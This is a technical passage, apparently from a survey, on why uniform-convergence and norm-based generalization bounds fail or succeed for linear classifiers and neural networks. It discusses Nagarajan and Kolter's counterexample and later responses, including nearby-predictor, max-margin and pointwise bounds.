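Using the median margin instead of 10 slowed the growth in the first row to n^0.48, but this choice already adds 0.5 to the bound because half of the training margins are below the median. The product of the spectral norms still grew like n^0.3 with squared loss, so the growth is not just a result of cross-entropy pushing the weights toward infinity.

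For a fixed training set of 16,384 examples, reducing the batch size lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the weights that has little effect on most predictions but increases the norms.

### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter construct a linear classification task to show that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. In each input, a few coordinates contain the signal 2y·u, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and another d coordinates contain Gaussian noise with a squared length of about 32. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase that example's margin. Its signal weights are then 2n·u, and its noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its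 label.

The signal adds 4 to every margin. On a training example, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain that example's own noise vector, so the margin is about 36. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/d). If d = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the margin is about 4 ± 1 and the error rate is about 0.004%.

Reversing the noise in every training input while keeping the signal and the label changes the margins to about 4 - 32 = -28, so the classifier gets the whole reversed set wrong. Yet the reversed set is just as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

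This defeats a two-sided uniform bound, even for a class containing only the classifiers that training produces. Such a bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the training and test errors of every classifier in the class differ by at most ε. The class may leave out classifiers learned from a collection of training sets whose total probability is at most δ.

1. A random training set S falls outside the collection where the bound applies with probability at most δ.
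2. The reversed set has the same distribution as S, so it also falls outside with probability at most δ.
3. The classifier learned from S has a high test error with probability at most δ. It gets any of the reversed set right with probability at most δ.
4. If δ is below 1/4, these four probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one S avoids all four problems. Its classifier has almost no test error but an error of 1 on the reversed set, where the bound must also hold. Therefore ε is close to 1.

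We cannot exclude the reversed sets as rare exceptions, because each is an ordinary training set for another classifier in the class. Limiting the norm of the weights does not help either. The weights have norm about 6√n, the inputs have norm about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36, so the complexity term 2MB/(γ√n) is about 1.9 at every sample size.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers the 0-1 loss and ramp losses, and it applies to this linear problem when d is larger than n by a logarithmic factor. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar result for a network of infinite width with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights, where the number of noise coordinates only has to grow like ln n. They do not prove such a result for deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

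The theorem also concerns only two-sided bounds. On the reversed set, the observed error is much higher than the test error, but a generalization guarantee only has to rule out a test error much higher than the observed one. A one-sided bound could easily hold for this class, since all of its classifiers have small test errors. The theorem still applies to standard Rademacher bounds, because symmetrization bounds the gap in both directions by the same complexity term. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual ways of applying PAC-Bayes bounds to networks without random noise have the same limitation.

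For ReLU networks, the evidence is an experiment with two classes, one spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two-layer networks with 100,000 hidden units on n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the training set, but the networks misclassified all of it because their decision boundaries bent around the training points. The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case.

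This failure depends on the data. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the networks classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument did not apply. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay, a point that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* repeats. This open question matters for norm bounds, which give the clearest support to training with small weights.

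Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple decision boundary with many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities would rarely affect new inputs but would be complex enough to make uniform convergence bounds large.

### Using a nearby predictor

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier that depends on only a few coordinates. Uniform convergence works well for this simpler classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. For a trained predictor f and a substitute q,

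R(f) - R_n(f) = [R(f) - R(q)] + [R(q) - R_n(q)] + [R_n(q) - R_n(f)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle difference. In the linear example, the last difference is zero because both classifiers fit the training data, and the first is 0.004%. But calculating the first difference requires knowing how the noise affects new examples, so part of the explanation has to come from a separate argument.

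One of the paper's examples uses inputs of 2d bits, labeled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the bitwise opposites of its training inputs (unless an opposite is also in the training set). It therefore has almost no test error, but it is wrong on the whole set of opposites, so two-sided uniform convergence fails. For each prediction, the substitute redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. For 100 bits, 1,000 examples and k = 20, the resulting bound on the gap is about 1.4%. Redrawing a fifth of each input is enough because the substitute is then very unlikely to be wrong on any particular opposite.

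The method also applies to linear regression with more features than examples. Here f is the minimum-norm predictor that fits the noisy labels exactly, and q fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The result holds if the inputs have enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise without affecting most predictions. In a correction, Negrea and colleagues note that their proof needs the same condition as an earlier one, so their method gives a new explanation of a known result but does not extend it.

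The method is circular if the substitute q is poorly chosen. If q = f, the middle difference is the original gap. If q ignores the training data, the middle difference is zero on average, but bounding the other two differences brings back the original problem. The method has not yet produced a small bound for a deep ReLU network on real data.

### Only predictors that fit the data

Another way to avoid the reversed sets is to consider only predictors with zero training error. This excludes the classifier learned from S when the sample is the reversed set, because it misclassifies that set. The class then depends on the sample, and the bound only has to limit the test error of the predictors that remain.

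*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes results by Zhou and colleagues (2020) and Koehler and colleagues (2021) bounding the test loss of every low-norm linear regression predictor that fits the training data exactly. However, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed that such bounds can still be loose for the minimum-norm predictor.

### Maximum margin and merely large margin

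Glasgow and colleagues extend the criticism to one-sided bounds, but under a stronger assumption. They require the bound to be useful for two distributions with opposite labeling rules, since we usually do not know the correct rule in advance.

Their linear problem again combines a signal with high-dimensional noise. Suppose that a classifier of norm 1 can reach a margin of 1 on the training data using only the signal, or a margin of 2 using only the noise. The maximum-margin classifier uses both and has a margin of √5 ≈ 2.24, of which the signal contributes 0.45 and the noise 1.79. If d is much larger than n, the noise part has little effect on new examples, so the classifier is almost always right about them.

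Reversing only the signal part lowers the training margins to 1.79 - 0.45 = 1.34. This is 60% of the maximum margin and still positive, so the classifier makes no training errors, but its test error is close to 1. Training would produce this classifier if the labeling rule were reversed, so a bound that is useful for both rules has to cover it.

A one-sided bound proportional to 1/γ must therefore be close to 1 at a margin of 1.34. It is still about 0.6 at the maximum margin, where the actual error is almost zero. A bound proportional to 1/γ² can fall only to 0.36 there. Glasgow and colleagues avoid this limitation by proving a bound that applies only to classifiers very close to the maximum margin.

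They prove similar results for two-layer networks on a version of the exclusive-or problem, where the activation is the ReLU output raised to a power between 1 and 2. Within a range of signal strengths, near-maximum-margin networks generalize but uniform bounds fail. This range disappears when the power is exactly 1, so the theorem does not show this for ordinary ReLU networks. It also assumes that training gets close to the maximum margin, whereas gradient flow can stop at about half of it in the example of Vardi and colleagues.

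### Why no bound is tight for every distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader limit on bounds that depend only on the training set and the learned function, including norm and margin bounds. If the function class can fit almost any labels, no such bound can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

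Suppose a million possible inputs are labeled by coin tosses, and two algorithms receive the same 1,000 labeled examples. One algorithm keeps these labels and guesses the rest at random, so its error rate is about 1/2. The other has all the correct labels built in, so its error rate is 0. Both output a random labeling that agrees with the training examples, so someone who sees only the examples and the output cannot tell which algorithm produced it. A valid bound computed from only the examples and the output must be at least about 1/2 for the first algorithm, so it must usually be that large for the second as well.

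A test set avoids this problem because it adds the information that the algorithm did not use the test examples. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that knowing the algorithm is not always enough. In some settings, if an algorithm learns certain distributions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions, so a tight bound needs some assumption about the data.

These theorems do not rule out a norm bound that is tight for a particular kind of data. For example, the bound could be small when a network with small weights can fit the labels with a large margin, and large for most other labelings.

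### Smaller classes and bounds for individual networks

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that two-sided uniform convergence bounds are vacuous for specific constructed problems, even when every classifier in the class has small test error. Several recent papers nonetheless treat uniform convergence as already refuted. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) write that the theorem makes any uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning. They attribute this to models in the set that memorize noise, but the theorem does not rely on such models.

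Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, similarly say that uniform bounds cannot explain generalization in deep learning. Yet their own main theorem uses the Rademacher complexity of two-layer networks whose weights all lie between -1 and 1. If a network of width h_0 in this class classifies all the data with a margin of at least c, then a network of width h that minimizes the logistic loss has an error rate of at most order

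h_0/(c·h) + d·(h_0 + c)·√(ln(4d))/(c·√n),

plus a confidence term. For ReLU networks, this bound improves with width, because a wider network can contain several copies of the smaller one and reach larger margins. The theorem requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss, but it shows that uniform convergence can still produce a guarantee for networks with more weights than examples.

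The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey replace the full class with the set of networks that training visits. For losses between 0 and 1, one of their theorems bounds the average gap by twice the Rademacher complexity of this smaller set plus, for the best choice of a free parameter,

3√( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL now measures how much the distribution of visited sets depends on the training data, compared with a prior chosen in advance. If we consider only the final network, the Rademacher complexity is zero and the only difficulty is bounding the KL term. For 60,000 examples, KL + ln(1/δ) must be at most 133 to keep that term at or below 0.1. Leroux and colleagues call such terms intractable for practical optimizers. Newer bounds replace them with stability assumptions, which we then have to verify for the training method.

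*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* instead gives each trained network its own complexity. The underlying measure is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the prior probability of a small neighborhood around the network. For fully connected networks, this leads to a gap of roughly

√( (1/n) × Σ (h_j + h_{j-1})·r_j ),

where h_j is the width of layer j and r_j is the effective number of directions that the inputs to the layer occupy. The bound contains no product of norms. In the paper's experiments, larger networks compressed their features more, and the measure fell. But for ten layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 examples, the expression already reaches 1 when the average r_j is about 3, even without constants.

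The proven version of this bound depends on the features of both the training data and new data. A version that uses only the training data requires an additional condition, and the paper calls verifying that condition "a substantive open problem".

Giving each network its own bound does not by itself avoid the earlier counterexample. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, in their linear problem, a two-sided bound for an individual classifier also fails if it has to hold on nearly every training set. The pointwise bound is consistent with this result because in that problem the number of input coordinates alone exceeds n, so the expression above is greater than 1.

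*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmically adjusted Rademacher complexity" in a different sense, for the random error in a gradient along the directions in which an optimizer can move. Its theorem bounds how much one update reduces the expected loss, assuming that the batch consists of fresh examples. It does not bound the gap between the training and test error of the final network, which has usually seen the same examples many times.
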